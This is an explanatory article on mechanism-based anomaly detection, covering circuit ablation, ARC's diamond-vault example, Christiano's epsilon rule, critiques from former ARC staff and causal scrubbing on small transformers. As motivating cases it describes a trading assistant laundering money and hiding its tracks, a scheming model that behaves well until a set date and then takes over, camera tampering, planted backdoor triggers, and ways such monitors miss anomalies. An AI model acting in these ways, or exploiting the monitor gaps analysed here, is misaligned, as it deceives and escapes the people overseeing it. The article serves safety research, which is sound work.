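# How incomplete circuit explanations limit mechanism-based anomaly detection

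## Circuits, explanations and the two ways an alarm can fail

Mechanistic anomaly detection monitors how a neural network computes its answers. It raises an alarm when the network reaches an output by an unusual internal route, even if the input and output both look normal. The idea was introduced in 2022 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers intend. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it using the example of a diamond in a vault and cameras that someone might tamper with.

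Some failures do not show in the output, which is the motive for mechanism-based anomaly detection. Neyman (2024) gives a hypothetical example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the theory behind such monitors. An AI financial assistant trades stocks, moves money between bank accounts and pays taxes. A second system checks the assistant's actions for legality and rewards it for making a profit. On every training input, the assistant earns its reward by trading well. Later it earns the same reward by laundering money and covering its tracks, and the checking system misses it. The reward is high both times, so the operator cannot tell the two cases apart from the reward alone.

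*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a definition. It applies to a network with a low average loss on its training inputs, where loss measures how badly the network does. A new input is a mechanistic anomaly if the network gets a low loss on it too, but for a "different reason" than the one behind its low average loss. Most of the difficulty is in defining "reason", and the research consists largely of attempts to replace the word with something a computer can check.

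In practice nobody has a full description of normal operation to compare against, so a detector needs examples. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) assume the operator has the finished network and a trusted set of inputs on which it works normally. The trusted set defines "normal". Their example is an image classifier that can answer "airplane" either because it responds to the features of an airplane or because it responds to a small checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to associate with that answer. The second route is a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger is present. Researchers use backdoors as test anomalies because they cannot readily obtain models that deceive of their own accord, and because whoever plants the trigger knows exactly which inputs should raise an alarm.

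Mechanism-based anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A photograph of an airplane from an odd angle is an unusual input, but it is not a mechanistic anomaly if the classifier recognizes it through the usual airplane features. An ordinary-looking photograph containing a trigger too faint to see is a mechanistic anomaly if the trigger causes the classifier's output.

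Some detectors work without an explanation of the normal route. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors directly on a model's internal features. The detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked on all of them. The alternative is to explain the normal route first, then raise an alarm wherever the explanation stops applying. Such an alarm can be no better than the explanation it relies on, and explanations of neural networks are nearly always incomplete.

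### Circuits and ablation

The usual form of explanation is a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out one behaviour. In a language model, the components might be attention heads, which move information from one word to another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on what happens inside networks, describes automated methods that search a network for the subgraph involved in a chosen task.

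The basic tool for finding and testing a circuit is ablation, which means replacing a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with another value to see what depends on it. A researcher runs the network on an input and records its answer, then runs it again on the same input with one component's activation replaced. The substitute might be zero, the component's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on some other input. The later layers then compute using the substitute. If the answer barely changes, it did not depend much on that component, at least for this input and this substitute. If it changes a lot, the component is a candidate for the circuit.

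Researchers also use ablation to test a candidate circuit as a whole, by ablating everything outside it. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the resulting output matches the full network's. Researchers commonly report faithfulness as an average over many inputs, but an alarm has to go off or stay quiet for each individual input.

To turn a circuit that is faithful on the trusted set into an alarm, an operator applies the same ablation to a new input. The residual for that input is the difference between the network's real output and the output the circuit predicts. If the residual is much larger than on trusted inputs, some part of the network outside the circuit contributed more to this answer than to the trusted ones.

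An explanation here is any claim about which mechanism produces a behaviour, stated so that someone can test it on an input, and a circuit is only one kind. Christiano and colleagues at ARC have in mind something closer to a mathematical proof, but with looser rules. Their explanation is a list of formal arguments about the network, which a hypothetical algorithm called a heuristic estimator would use to estimate the network's loss. With no arguments, the estimate should be as high as the loss of a randomly initialised network, and good arguments about the network's structure should lower it towards the true, low value. To detect anomalies, the operator collects arguments that account for the low loss on normal inputs, uses only those arguments to estimate the loss on a new input, and flags the input if the estimate is high but the actual loss is low.

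### Separating mechanisms without describing them

Neither kind of alarm requires anyone to describe what the mechanism does. Sharkey and colleagues split the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition (breaking it into parts), description (working out what each part is for) and validation (checking the descriptions). They argue that flagging anomalies mainly needs progress in decomposition, because one has to be confident about what counts as a single mechanism. Deep descriptions may be unnecessary as long as the anomalies show up. It is enough to observe that a part that had no effect on trusted inputs now has one.

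Christiano and colleagues make the same point about formal arguments. A person could check each step of such an argument without understanding the whole. That matters if some of what networks learn has no short, human-readable explanation. Keenan and colleagues see the detector as a first stage that flags when an unusual mechanism is active, after which interpretability researchers find out what the mechanism is.

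This saves some work, but less than it seems to, because decomposition is itself an unsolved problem. The obvious parts to use are individual neurons and attention heads, but Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that both respond to several unrelated things. If a normal mechanism and an anomalous one run through the same head, a circuit that includes the head includes some of both, and ablating everything outside the circuit will leave part of the anomaly in place. The leading alternative, sparse dictionary learning, rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few units drawn from a large learned set. According to Sharkey and colleagues, current versions identify the active units, which is not the same as identifying the active mechanisms, because the network's parameters implement the mechanisms.

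Another drawback of doing without descriptions is that an operator who receives an alarm learns only that the route is new, not whether it is harmful.

### False alarms and misses

A detector gives each input a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which an input raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of anomalous inputs that do. Lowering the threshold increases both rates, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It equals the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fitted a detector to easy trusted examples, none of them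 anomalous, and then measured its AUROC at telling anomalous examples from normal ones on harder material.

An operator can estimate the false-alarm rate in advance, using trusted inputs held back from the fitting. The detection rate can't be estimated this way, because that requires examples of anomalies, and nobody knows beforehand what the anomalies will look like. Planted backdoors can stand in for them, but a detector that catches planted backdoors may not catch other anomalies.

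In the post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher describes the same two failures at the level of concepts. A narrow definition of "acting for the usual reasons" will set off many alarms in harmless but unfamiliar situations, while a broad one will let harmful behaviour go undetected. The post's example is a schemer, a model that behaves well in training only because good behaviour helps it gain power later. When it turns on its operators, it does so because that is now the most useful step towards power, which on a broad reading is the same reason it had for behaving well. The author accepts that a line between the two definitions may exist, but sees no good argument that it must.

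### A program with two reasons

Both failures are easier to see in an example from Neyman's thesis, where every input can be counted. A program takes three positive integers a, b and c, computes max(a, b) and max(b, c), and accepts (outputs 1) if the two are equal. It usually accepts because b is at least as large as both a and c, so both maxima are b. Rarely, it accepts because a and c are equal. Running the program on random triples would give a good estimate of how often it accepts but no information about why, so Neyman argues for working from the program's structure instead.

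The thesis gives no counts. The ones below, and all the rates that follow from them, are original working for this example, and anyone can check them with a few sums. Let each number run from 1 to 10, which makes 1,000 triples. For the usual reason, a and c can each be anything from 1 up to b, which gives b² triples for each value of b, and 1 + 4 + 9 + … + 100 = 385. If b is not the largest, the two maxima can only agree when a = c with both larger than b. That happens in 45 triples, one for each pair of different numbers between 1 and 10. The program therefore accepts 430 triples and rejects 570. (In another 55 triples a = c but b is at least as large. Both reasons hold there, and they count among the 385, because the size of b is enough by itself.)

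Suppose the 385 acceptances are normal and the 45 are anomalies. Ablation separates them completely, given the right substitute value. The test overwrites a with 1 in an accepted triple and runs the program again. For (3, 7, 5) this gives (1, 7, 5), where both maxima are still 7, so the program still accepts. For (9, 4, 9) it gives (1, 4, 9), where the maxima are 4 and 9, so the program rejects. All 385 normal triples are still accepted after the change, and all 45 anomalies are rejected. An operator could run this test without knowing that the program compares maxima.

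However, the result depends heavily on the substitute value. Overwriting a with 10 instead flips 285 of the 385 normal acceptances and 36 of the 45 anomalies. This gives a false-alarm rate of 74.0%, a detection rate of 80% and an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

Neyman makes the same separation with an estimator. Suppose the only argument it receives is a proof that the program accepts whenever b is at least as large as a and c. For (3, 7, 5), the estimate and the real output are both 1, so the residual is zero. For (9, 4, 9), the real output is still 1, but the argument does not apply, so the estimate should be close to zero and the residual close to 1. This works only if the estimator does not run the program. If it did, it would output 1 for (9, 4, 9) too, and the residual would be zero for every input. Neyman's rule is that the estimator must take full account of the arguments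 it receives but need not get the right answer when they fall short. He is clear that the estimator is hypothetical, and that the arguments for a network nobody understands would still have to be found. He hopes to learn them by gradient descent alongside the network.

### Three explanations of the same program

Suppose an operator has three explanations of why the program accepts, and uses each one separately to flag every acceptance it does not fit. The first is exact and says the program accepts because b is at least as large as both a and c. The second is partial and gives the same reason, but only for b of 6 or more. The third is loose and says the program accepts because b is at least 2. A loose explanation also holds for inputs handled by a different mechanism.

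| Explanation | Acceptances it fits (of 430) | Normal acceptances flagged (of 385) | Anomalies caught (of 45) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: b at least as large as a and c | 385 (89.5%) | 0 | 45 | 1.00 |
| Partial: the same, only for b of 6 or more | 330 (76.7%) | 55 (14.3%) | 45 | 0.93 |
| Loose: b is at least 2 | 420 (97.7%) | 1 (0.3%) | 9 (20%) | 0.60 |

The partial explanation fails by raising false alarms. It flags the 55 normal acceptances in which b is 5 or less, but it still catches every anomaly because it is correct about the cases it covers. Someone using it could discover the problem from trusted inputs alone, if some of them have b at 5 or less.

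The loose explanation fails the other way, by missing anomalies. Trusted inputs barely reveal this, because it holds for 384 of the 385 normal acceptances, all but (1, 1, 1). It also holds for 36 of the 45 anomalies, which therefore pass without an alarm. Inspecting its alarms doesn't expose the problem either, since nine of the ten are genuine. Finding the flaw requires looking at inputs that the program rejects, which someone who tests explanations only where the behaviour occurs will never do. Of the 1,000 triples, 900 have b of at least 2, and the program accepts 420 of those, or 46.7%. It accepts 43.0% of all triples, so knowing that b is at least 2 barely helps predict whether the program will accept. The program accepts every triple that satisfies the exact or partial explanation.

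The first column of figures shows coverage, the share of the behaviour on normal inputs that an explanation accounts for, as an analyst would calculate it by assuming that all 430 acceptances are normal. The loose explanation has the highest coverage, at 97.7%, but is by far the worst detector of the three. Some of that coverage consists of anomalies that the explanation also accounts for.

Coverage also depends on which inputs are common. If the numbers run up to 100 instead of 10, the usual reason accounts for 338,350 acceptances and the a = c route for 4,950. The exact explanation then covers 98.6% of acceptances, though neither it nor the program has changed. When anomalies are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. A partial explanation that covers only cases where b is 53 or more has the same false-alarm rate as before, 14.3%, and still catches every anomaly, but only 9.3% of its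 53,180 alarms are genuine, compared with 45% when the numbers ran up to 10. The AUROC is 0.93 in both cases because it does not depend on how rare the anomalies are.

Even with the exact explanation, the same program, explanation and coverage figure are compatible with alarms that are all correct or all false. With numbers up to 10, suppose the analyst knows only that the explanation covers 89.5% of acceptances, leaving 45. If ties between a and c above b never occur in the trusted set, those 45 come from a mechanism foreign to normal operation, and every alarm is correct. But if such ties occur in everyday use and the operator has no objection to them, the a = c route is a second normal mechanism that nobody has explained. All 45 alarms are then false, for a false-alarm rate of 45 in 430, or 10.5%.

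The answer depends on what the trusted set contains, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* expresses doubt that anyone can assemble a training set varied enough to include all normal behaviour and clean enough to include no bad behaviour. Improving the explanation does not remove this doubt. Somebody has to examine the leftover 45 inputs to find out what they are, and either work out the route they take or find trusted inputs that take it too.

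## The vault example: how much an explanation must account for

An operator can also handle leftover inputs with a rule instead of examining each one. Paul Christiano proposed such a rule in 2022, in the ARC post that introduced mechanistic anomaly detection. The post informally describes his work with Mark Xu, also a researcher at ARC. The rule lets an operator calculate how much of a model's behaviour an explanation must account for.

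In the post, an AI system predicts what a set of cameras will show over the next hour, and the operator uses the predictions to choose a plan for protecting a diamond in a vault. In every training example where the diamond appears to stay in the vault, it really does stay. The operator wants to reject any plan that ends with the diamond gone but the cameras still appearing to show it, whether because someone tampered with the cameras or because someone left a fake. The predicted pictures look the same whether the diamond is still there or not.

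Christiano starts from how specific those pictures are. An image of a diamond is a pattern of millions of pixels, it is consistent across cameras at different angles, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next. Something in the predictor's weights must produce these regularities. If the predictor works like a simulation of physics, the normal reason might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same but the atoms change, so the normal reason no longer applies. It doesn't apply to tampered cameras either, because they no longer pick up that light. Christiano argues that it wouldn't apply even if the fake were accurate to the last atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, whereas the theft is a large disturbance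 that somebody has arranged to end with the same arrangement of atoms.

He suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason. If he is right, the operator doesn't have to list the ways to fake the picture. He doesn't specify exactly what an explanation is. ARC hoped to use heuristic arguments, and he mentions causal scrubbing, an ablation test from Redwood Research, as another candidate.

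### Scoring an input by its worst case

A real network probably has many reasons for predicting a safe-looking diamond, and tampering may be one of them. Even if nobody tampers with the cameras in any training example, tampering may still have some small probability on the training distribution, so the best explanation of the predictions would include it alongside the normal reasons. An alarm that went off only when the whole explanation failed would then miss it. Christiano's rule tests parts of the explanation instead:

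1. Split the explanation into separate reasons, and estimate what share of the reassuring pictures in the training set each one accounts for.
2. Choose a number ε (epsilon) that is larger than the total share of all the bad reasons. The operator doesn't need to know which reasons are bad, only that together they are rarer than this.
3. Call a subset of the reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour.
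4. Given a new input with a reassuring picture, work out how much of the effect each plausibly good subset explains, and take the lowest figure as the score. A low score raises an alarm.

The minimum in the last step is a precaution. The truly good reasons form one of the plausibly good subsets, since the bad ones account for less than ε, but the operator cannot tell which subset. If any of these subsets leaves the new picture unexplained, the picture might have a bad reason behind it.

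In the simplest case, each picture has exactly one reason behind it, and the score is either 0 or 1. A subset can omit a reason and still qualify only if that reason accounts for at most ε of the behaviour. The rule therefore flags an input exactly when the reason behind it was that rare in training. The calculation uses no information about theft or cameras, so it detects tampering only as long as tampering is rarer than every normal reason.

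### Five reasons for a reassuring picture

Suppose the diamond appears safe for five reasons. In 60% of the training inputs with a reassuring picture, nobody tries to steal it. In 25% a guard turns the thief away, in 10% the lock holds, and in 4.5% a dog scares the thief off. In the remaining 0.5% somebody has tampered with the cameras. (These figures, and the rates that follow from them, are original working and not ARC's. The false-alarm rates are shares of the 99.5% of inputs that are normal.)

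With ε at 0.01, a plausibly good subset has to account for at least 99% of the behaviour. Without tampering, the remaining reasons account for 99.5%, which is enough, but without the dog they account for only 95.5%. So every qualifying subset contains all four normal reasons, but one of these subsets leaves out tampering, the only reason that raises an alarm.

With ε at 0.05, an operator can leave out the dog too. The rule still catches all the tampering, but it also flags every input in which the dog did its job, and nine in ten alarms are false. An ε of 0.003 is too low because it is below the true rate of tampering. No subset that leaves anything out qualifies, so the tampered pictures pass.

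Now suppose the researchers who wrote the explanation never found out about the lock. Their four remaining reasons account for 90% of the behaviour, so no subset of them can reach 99% or 95%, and the rule gives no score until the operator raises ε to 0.10. Then only the full set of four reasons qualifies, and tampering passes because it is one of them. An input in which the lock held always scores 0, a false alarm, because no subset contains the lock. Raising ε to 0.11 lets a subset without tampering qualify, so the rule catches tampering again, but the false alarms about the lock remain.

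| Explanation | ε | Normal reasons that raise an alarm | False-alarm rate | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five reasons | 0.003 | none | 0% | passes |
| All five reasons | 0.01 | none | 0% | caught |
| All five reasons | 0.05 | dog | 4.5% | caught |
| Lock missing | 0.05 | no subset qualifies | – | – |
| Lock missing | 0.10 | lock | 10.1% | passes |
| Lock missing | 0.11 | lock | 10.1% | caught |
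| Lock missing | 0.15 | lock, dog | 14.6% | caught |

For the rule to work, the unexplained part of the behaviour must be smaller than ε, with enough room left over to drop tampering. And ε must be smaller than the share of the rarest normal mechanism, or the rule will flag that mechanism. The unexplained part must therefore be smaller than the rarest normal mechanism's share. An explanation can miss some odd inputs, each of which will raise a false alarm, but not a whole mechanism.

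In this vault, the rarest normal mechanism has a share of 4.5% and tampering has 0.5%, so the unexplained remainder must stay below 4% and the explanation must cover more than 96% of the behaviour. If the dog were needed in only 1% of cases, the explanation would have to cover more than 99.5%. The required coverage depends on how rare the rarest normal mechanism is, so no single figure is enough in every case.

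An operator could relax the rule by asking for 1 − ε of whatever the explanation covers, instead of 1 − ε of the whole behaviour. (In Christiano's simple formula the two are the same, because the listed reasons account for everything.) With the lock missing from the explanation and ε back at 0.01, the rule would catch tampering, since dropping tampering from the explanation loses only 0.5 of the 90 points covered. But the lock would still cause false alarms, and the operator would lose the warning that something is missing. An explanation that covered only the nights when nobody tried to steal the diamond would qualify just as easily, and it would raise an alarm on two inputs in five.

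### A billion rare mechanisms

The vault has four normal mechanisms, each fairly common. Christiano considers a behaviour with a billion equally important ones, perhaps a billion types of object permanence (objects continuing to exist and staying where they are), with ε at one in a billion. In this example, a new picture is reassuring because of type number 79,927,168, which accounts for no more of the behaviour than tampering might, so the rule cannot distinguish the two.

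Christiano calls false alarms of this kind mild and manageable. But in the simplest version of the rule, every normal input would raise an alarm, because each of the billion types has a share of one in a billion and an operator could leave out any of them.

He offers two solutions. The first is to make ε even smaller, which is legitimate only if tampering is that rare in the training set. Counting reassuring pictures can't establish this, because tampering produces them too, so the assurance has to come from careful data preparation. The second is to ask the AI for a distribution of plans that resembles the normal mixture of reasons. If the plans draw evenly on all billion types, leaving out any one type loses only a billionth of the effect, but if they rely heavily on tampering, leaving out tampering loses much of it.

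Filan (2023) interviewed Xu about the same problem for the podcast AXRP. Xu distinguishes between the case where new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs and the case where the world has changed. He considers the first case manageable. A detector could flag every mechanism that never occurred in training, and with a million clean training samples its false-alarm rate would be around one in a million. Collecting more samples could lower the rate further.

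That estimate depends on there being few mechanisms. If there are a billion equally common ones, a million samples can contain at most a million of them, and at least 99.9% of new normal inputs will use a mechanism that the training set lacks. Xu answered a similar worry from Filan by saying that mechanisms are general. An AI that learned to add during training uses the same algorithm on numbers larger than any it has seen, and this should not raise an alarm. An operator would therefore want an explanation that uses a few broad mechanisms but is not so broad that it becomes loose.

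Christiano also warns against giving the operator too much freedom in choosing subsets. The choice has to be like keeping some terms of a sum and dropping others. If it is more like training a classifier that can label each individual case good or bad, he writes, then some plausibly good subset will explain any given instance. The same freedom can also cause the opposite failure. The subset "every reassuring picture except this one" accounts for practically all of the behaviour but leaves this one unexplained, so the minimum would be zero for every input. The explanation therefore has to cover enough of the behaviour and also come in parts that correspond to separate mechanisms. Finding such parts is the unsolved problem of decomposition.

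### When the unusual reason is a good one

Even an explanation that covers 100% of the training behaviour, divided into the right parts, will lead to false alarms if the AI does something both new and good. Christiano regards this as a more severe problem than the rare mechanisms. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, but somebody does in deployment, and the AI stops the thief with a new defence. The cameras correctly show that the diamond is safe, but the reason it is safe accounted for none of the training behaviour. That share is below any ε the operator could choose, so the detector flags the defence just as it would flag tampering.

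Filan raised a harder case with Xu. An AI checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then takes over, but its developers train it only up to day 40. Since the AI goes through the same steps every day, Filan asked whether day 50 would be an anomaly at all. Xu replied that a proper explanation of the good behaviour in training has to include the date check and the fact that the check always comes out the same way. On day 50 it comes out differently, so the explanation fails and the operator gets an alarm. An explanation that left out the check and covered only the fact that the AI follows its plan would fit day 50 as well as day 1.

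So Xu needs the explanation to be detailed, but he acknowledged that a detailed explanation can make harmless changes look anomalous. For example, if a model was trained before 2024, every date in its training data is earlier than 2024. When the model is first used in 2024, that pattern breaks for an innocent reason.

Filan gave the example of a person learning chess, whose reasoning about the game is new and resembles their earlier reasoning only at a very general level. But at that level, a scheming model that takes over is also doing what it always did. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

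Christiano gives some reasons for continuing despite the problem. An AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still find plans that no human would understand, as long as the diamond appears on camera for the same underlying reason. And in some uses a false alarm does little harm. If the worry is that a model will turn against its operators, they can look more closely at every unfamiliar situation, or shut the model down and retrain it on the input that set off the alarm. He admits that this fails when even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or when nobody can judge the flagged input. It also fails if unfamiliar situations arise every day, since people would soon stop looking closely.

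### Adding a second sensor

Christiano's main hope is a remedy that uses more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate, and a reassuring report now means that the camera and the plate both look undisturbed. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if the AI defeats a thief, the diamond is safe and its safety causes both readings. A robber who fakes the evidence produces both readings without the diamond being safe. He suggests tracing the causes of each reading backwards to the earliest point where they meet, and taking that point to be what the operator cares about.

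To build this into the rule, he looks at the agreement between the two readings. As before, a candidate part of the explanation must account for 1 − ε of the agreement on the training set, and the operator looks for the candidate that accounts for the least agreement on the new input. The candidate must now also account for each reading separately on that input.

After a clever defence, a candidate explanation must include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety to account for the camera's reading. It must also include the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement between the sensors, because that link produces nearly all the agreement in training. Together these links account for the agreement on the new input, so there is no alarm. After tampering, a candidate can include the links from the tampering to the camera and to the plate but omit the link from the tampering to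 the sensors' agreement, because that link contributed almost nothing in training. It then accounts for each reading but not for why they agree, so the operator gets an alarm.

The agreement here is a covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. Two sensors that never change have a covariance of zero, so the training set would need some cases in which the diamond is gone and both sensors show it. ARC thought the remedy was plausible for the simple explanations it was studying at the time, which follow averages and correlations through a network's layers. It had mostly set the idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

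### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, whose doubts about assembling a trusted set came up earlier, worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. After leaving, he published a series of posts about ARC's plans, beginning with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He says he never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking, so his account of their views may contain mistakes.

Matolcsi's post on anomaly detection gives a stranger version of the clever defence. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in training, to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that anyone could draw a boundary that makes camera tampering anomalous and this defence normal. He and his former colleagues agreed that such events would cause false alarms, but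 they disagreed about how often. He expected an alarm whenever a robber turned up with a slightly different drill, while others thought it would take something more outlandish. He adds that the disagreement may not mean much, because nobody has an algorithm to disagree about.

A definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to cover the nanobots may also cover a schemer. Matolcsi also points out that a schemer may already have committed small, invisible acts of subversion in training. Under Christiano's rule, those acts would add to the share of bad reasons, and an operator who didn't know about them might set ε too low.

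By the time Matolcsi left, ARC was proposing to tell good novelty from bad by testing what happens when part of a plan is missing. If an AI tampers with two cameras and someone deletes half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. Deleting half of an honest defence might let the thief succeed, but the cameras would still agree. So the operator would use the predictor to find what the cameras would show after various parts of the plan, and reject the plan if the views were inconsistent for any part.

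Matolcsi thinks this is clever and may sometimes be useful, but he sees several problems. The AI might hire people to do the tampering, or build another AI to do it, and half of that plan is no more likely to produce an inconsistent picture than half of an honest one. ARC might respond by deleting parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with this camera", but he never understood how that would work. An honest defence also relies on facts like the constancy of gravity, and he has no idea whether the picture would stay consistent if those were deleted. Checking every part of a plan would also take exponential time, though this worries him less.

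The test also fails if the robber, rather than the AI, attacks the cameras. An honest AI then defends all of them, so carrying out half of its plan defends only half. The undefended cameras show a false picture while the defended ones don't, which makes the honest plan look like tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness but has no solution.

Researchers can avoid the question of what counts as normal by assuming a trusted but slow model. An anomaly is then any input on which the fast, untrusted model acts differently from how the slow one would have, so a defence with nanobots is normal if the slow model would have chosen it. ARC often works with this simpler problem, which it calls safe distillation. Matolcsi agrees that it makes the question clear, but doubts that it helps to answer it. His example is a strong chess network paired with a search through every possible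 continuation. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching parts of the network to parts of the search in a way that would explain why. Without such a match, the detector must again rely on examples.

### What ARC says now

In a reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher said that false positives in anomaly detection were among the objections that concerned them most. They said the team was focusing for now on a more limited goal, a theory of heuristic arguments that works for neural networks.

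A 2026 comment under the same post, from someone who had recently returned to ARC, describes a much higher standard for explanations. ARC had once expected to take some facts about a model's computation for granted, such as a chess program's estimate that a queen is worth nine pawns. But then nothing prevented it from also taking "the model tells the truth" for granted, and that explanation would fit a model that is honest only while honesty benefits it. ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to take as given only facts about the outside world that have to be learned from data.

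The comment's example of such a fact is that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". It is simple, and a tiny part of the model can store it. The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts should not accept it as a starting point. The comment estimates that a network with a trillion parameters would need an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters. Under Christiano's rule, such an explanation would bring the unexplained remainder close to zero, at least for the computational part, but it would not change the score of a clever defence that had never occurred in training.

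Mechanism-based anomaly detection is now a lower priority for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which proposed the idea. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) lists it as an optional ingredient of ARC's agenda. The ARC researcher who wrote it stresses that he is not speaking for the organisation. He writes that nobody has turned the hope that the method will work into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for it. He cannot say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. His description matches Matolcsi's complaint that there is no algorithm to argue about. After proposing the idea, ARC did analyse a formal version of backdoor detection as a game between an attacker and a defender, but in that game the attacker plants the anomaly, so nobody has to decide what counts as one.

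When Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that he still believes explanations will help define goals by what causes a pattern of observations, which is the idea behind the vault. But ARC has spent little time on this lately, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. In the comments, he says the "philosophically tangled part" of the project is pointing to something like the presence of a diamond through the regularities it causes, and that his ideas about this are "far from a complete story".

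In the same comments, Christiano describes a use of explanations that doesn't depend on defining "the usual reason". An operator would ask an estimator how likely it is that an incident would look horribly wrong to someone who investigated it. The estimate should jump when a model begins a takeover attempt and stay low during a successful defence of the diamond, however strange the method. This would avoid false alarms about good, novel behaviour, but it would miss any takeover so well hidden that an investigation would find nothing. He says that handling those cases leads back to the problem of the diamond.

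Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan assumes that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains, which he thinks is less likely than not. ARC cannot yet produce the exhaustive explanations it wants, even for the simplest networks. It uses a set of small models called AlgZoo as test cases, and Christiano says that explaining them would be a huge milestone.

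## Small transformers: how much of the loss an explanation recovers

ARC wants explanations that leave almost nothing out, but researchers' explanations of small networks leave out a lot, even when the network has only two layers. The researchers measured this with a test from *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. ARC expected causal scrubbing to run into much the same difficulties as its own heuristic arguments.

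### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping activations. If, according to the explanation, two inputs are alike in every way that matters to a component, the component's activation on one should work just as well on the other. Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. Suppose the explanation is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B does the same for the second number, and component D checks whether either test succeeded. The third number and another component, C, play no part. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3, so A's activations on them should be interchangeable. C's activation can come from any input.

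The test applies this idea to the whole network at once:

1. Pick a random input from the dataset.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each component in the explanation, pick another random input that agrees on whatever the component supposedly computes, and use that input to work out the activation.
3. For each component outside the explanation, use its activation on a random input.
4. Make all these swaps in the same run, and record the loss.
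5. Repeat many times and average.

If the explanation is right, the loss should barely change. Using activations from other inputs avoids some of the trouble with substitute values in the three-number program, where overwriting a with 10 ruined a test that worked with 1. Setting an activation to zero or to its average can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. An activation from another input is a value the component does produce, but it carries no information about the current input.

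### The fraction of loss recovered

A raw loss is hard to judge, so the researchers put it on a scale:

fraction of loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − the full model's loss)

An explanation that preserves the model's performance scores 100%, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 0%. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't strictly a fraction.

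Redwood Research tested explanations of a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The percentage of loss recovered depends on the baseline, which here was the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers. The researchers believed that two attention heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open as closed ones, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. An explanation that specified how the first two heads get their information recovered 88% of the loss. Specifying the third head's method instead gave 84%, and specifying both gave 72%. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail.

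Because the loss is an average, very different explanations can have the same score. Take 100 normal tokens (words or pieces of words), and suppose the full model has a loss of 0.160 on each and the baseline is 0.213. One explanation gives a loss of 0.1653 on every token. Another gives exactly 0.160 on 90 tokens and 0.213 on the other 10, where it fails completely. Both average 0.1653, so both recover 90%. (These figures are original working, though the two losses match the study described below.)

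Suppose an anomaly's low loss depends entirely on a route that the explanation omits. Its residual, measured here as scrubbed loss minus real loss, is 0.053.

| Explanation | Loss recovered | Residual on normal tokens | False-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.01 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight shortfall everywhere | 90% | 0.0053 on all 100 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Total failure on a few | 90% | 0 on 90 tokens, 0.053 on 10 | 10% | 0.95 |

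Both detectors catch the anomaly. But if one token in a thousand is anomalous, only about 1% of the second detector's alarms are genuine, and no threshold can fix this because the anomaly looks the same as the ten failures.

Scoring an explanation by how many cases it gets exactly right doesn't help either. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind a closely related test, in which researchers make matching swaps in the network and in the explanation and check that both outputs change in the same way. According to a comment under the Redwood Research post, early work on that approach scored an explanation by the largest share of inputs on which it was perfect. An explanation that falls slightly short on every input would then score 0%, and one that fails completely on a few tokens would score 90%, although the first makes the better detector.

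### Explaining two induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* is the most detailed example. It covers a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no other processing layers. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose the name "Dursley" has appeared once, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When the model reaches "urs" again, the head attends to the "ley" that followed it last time and makes "ley" more likely as the next token.

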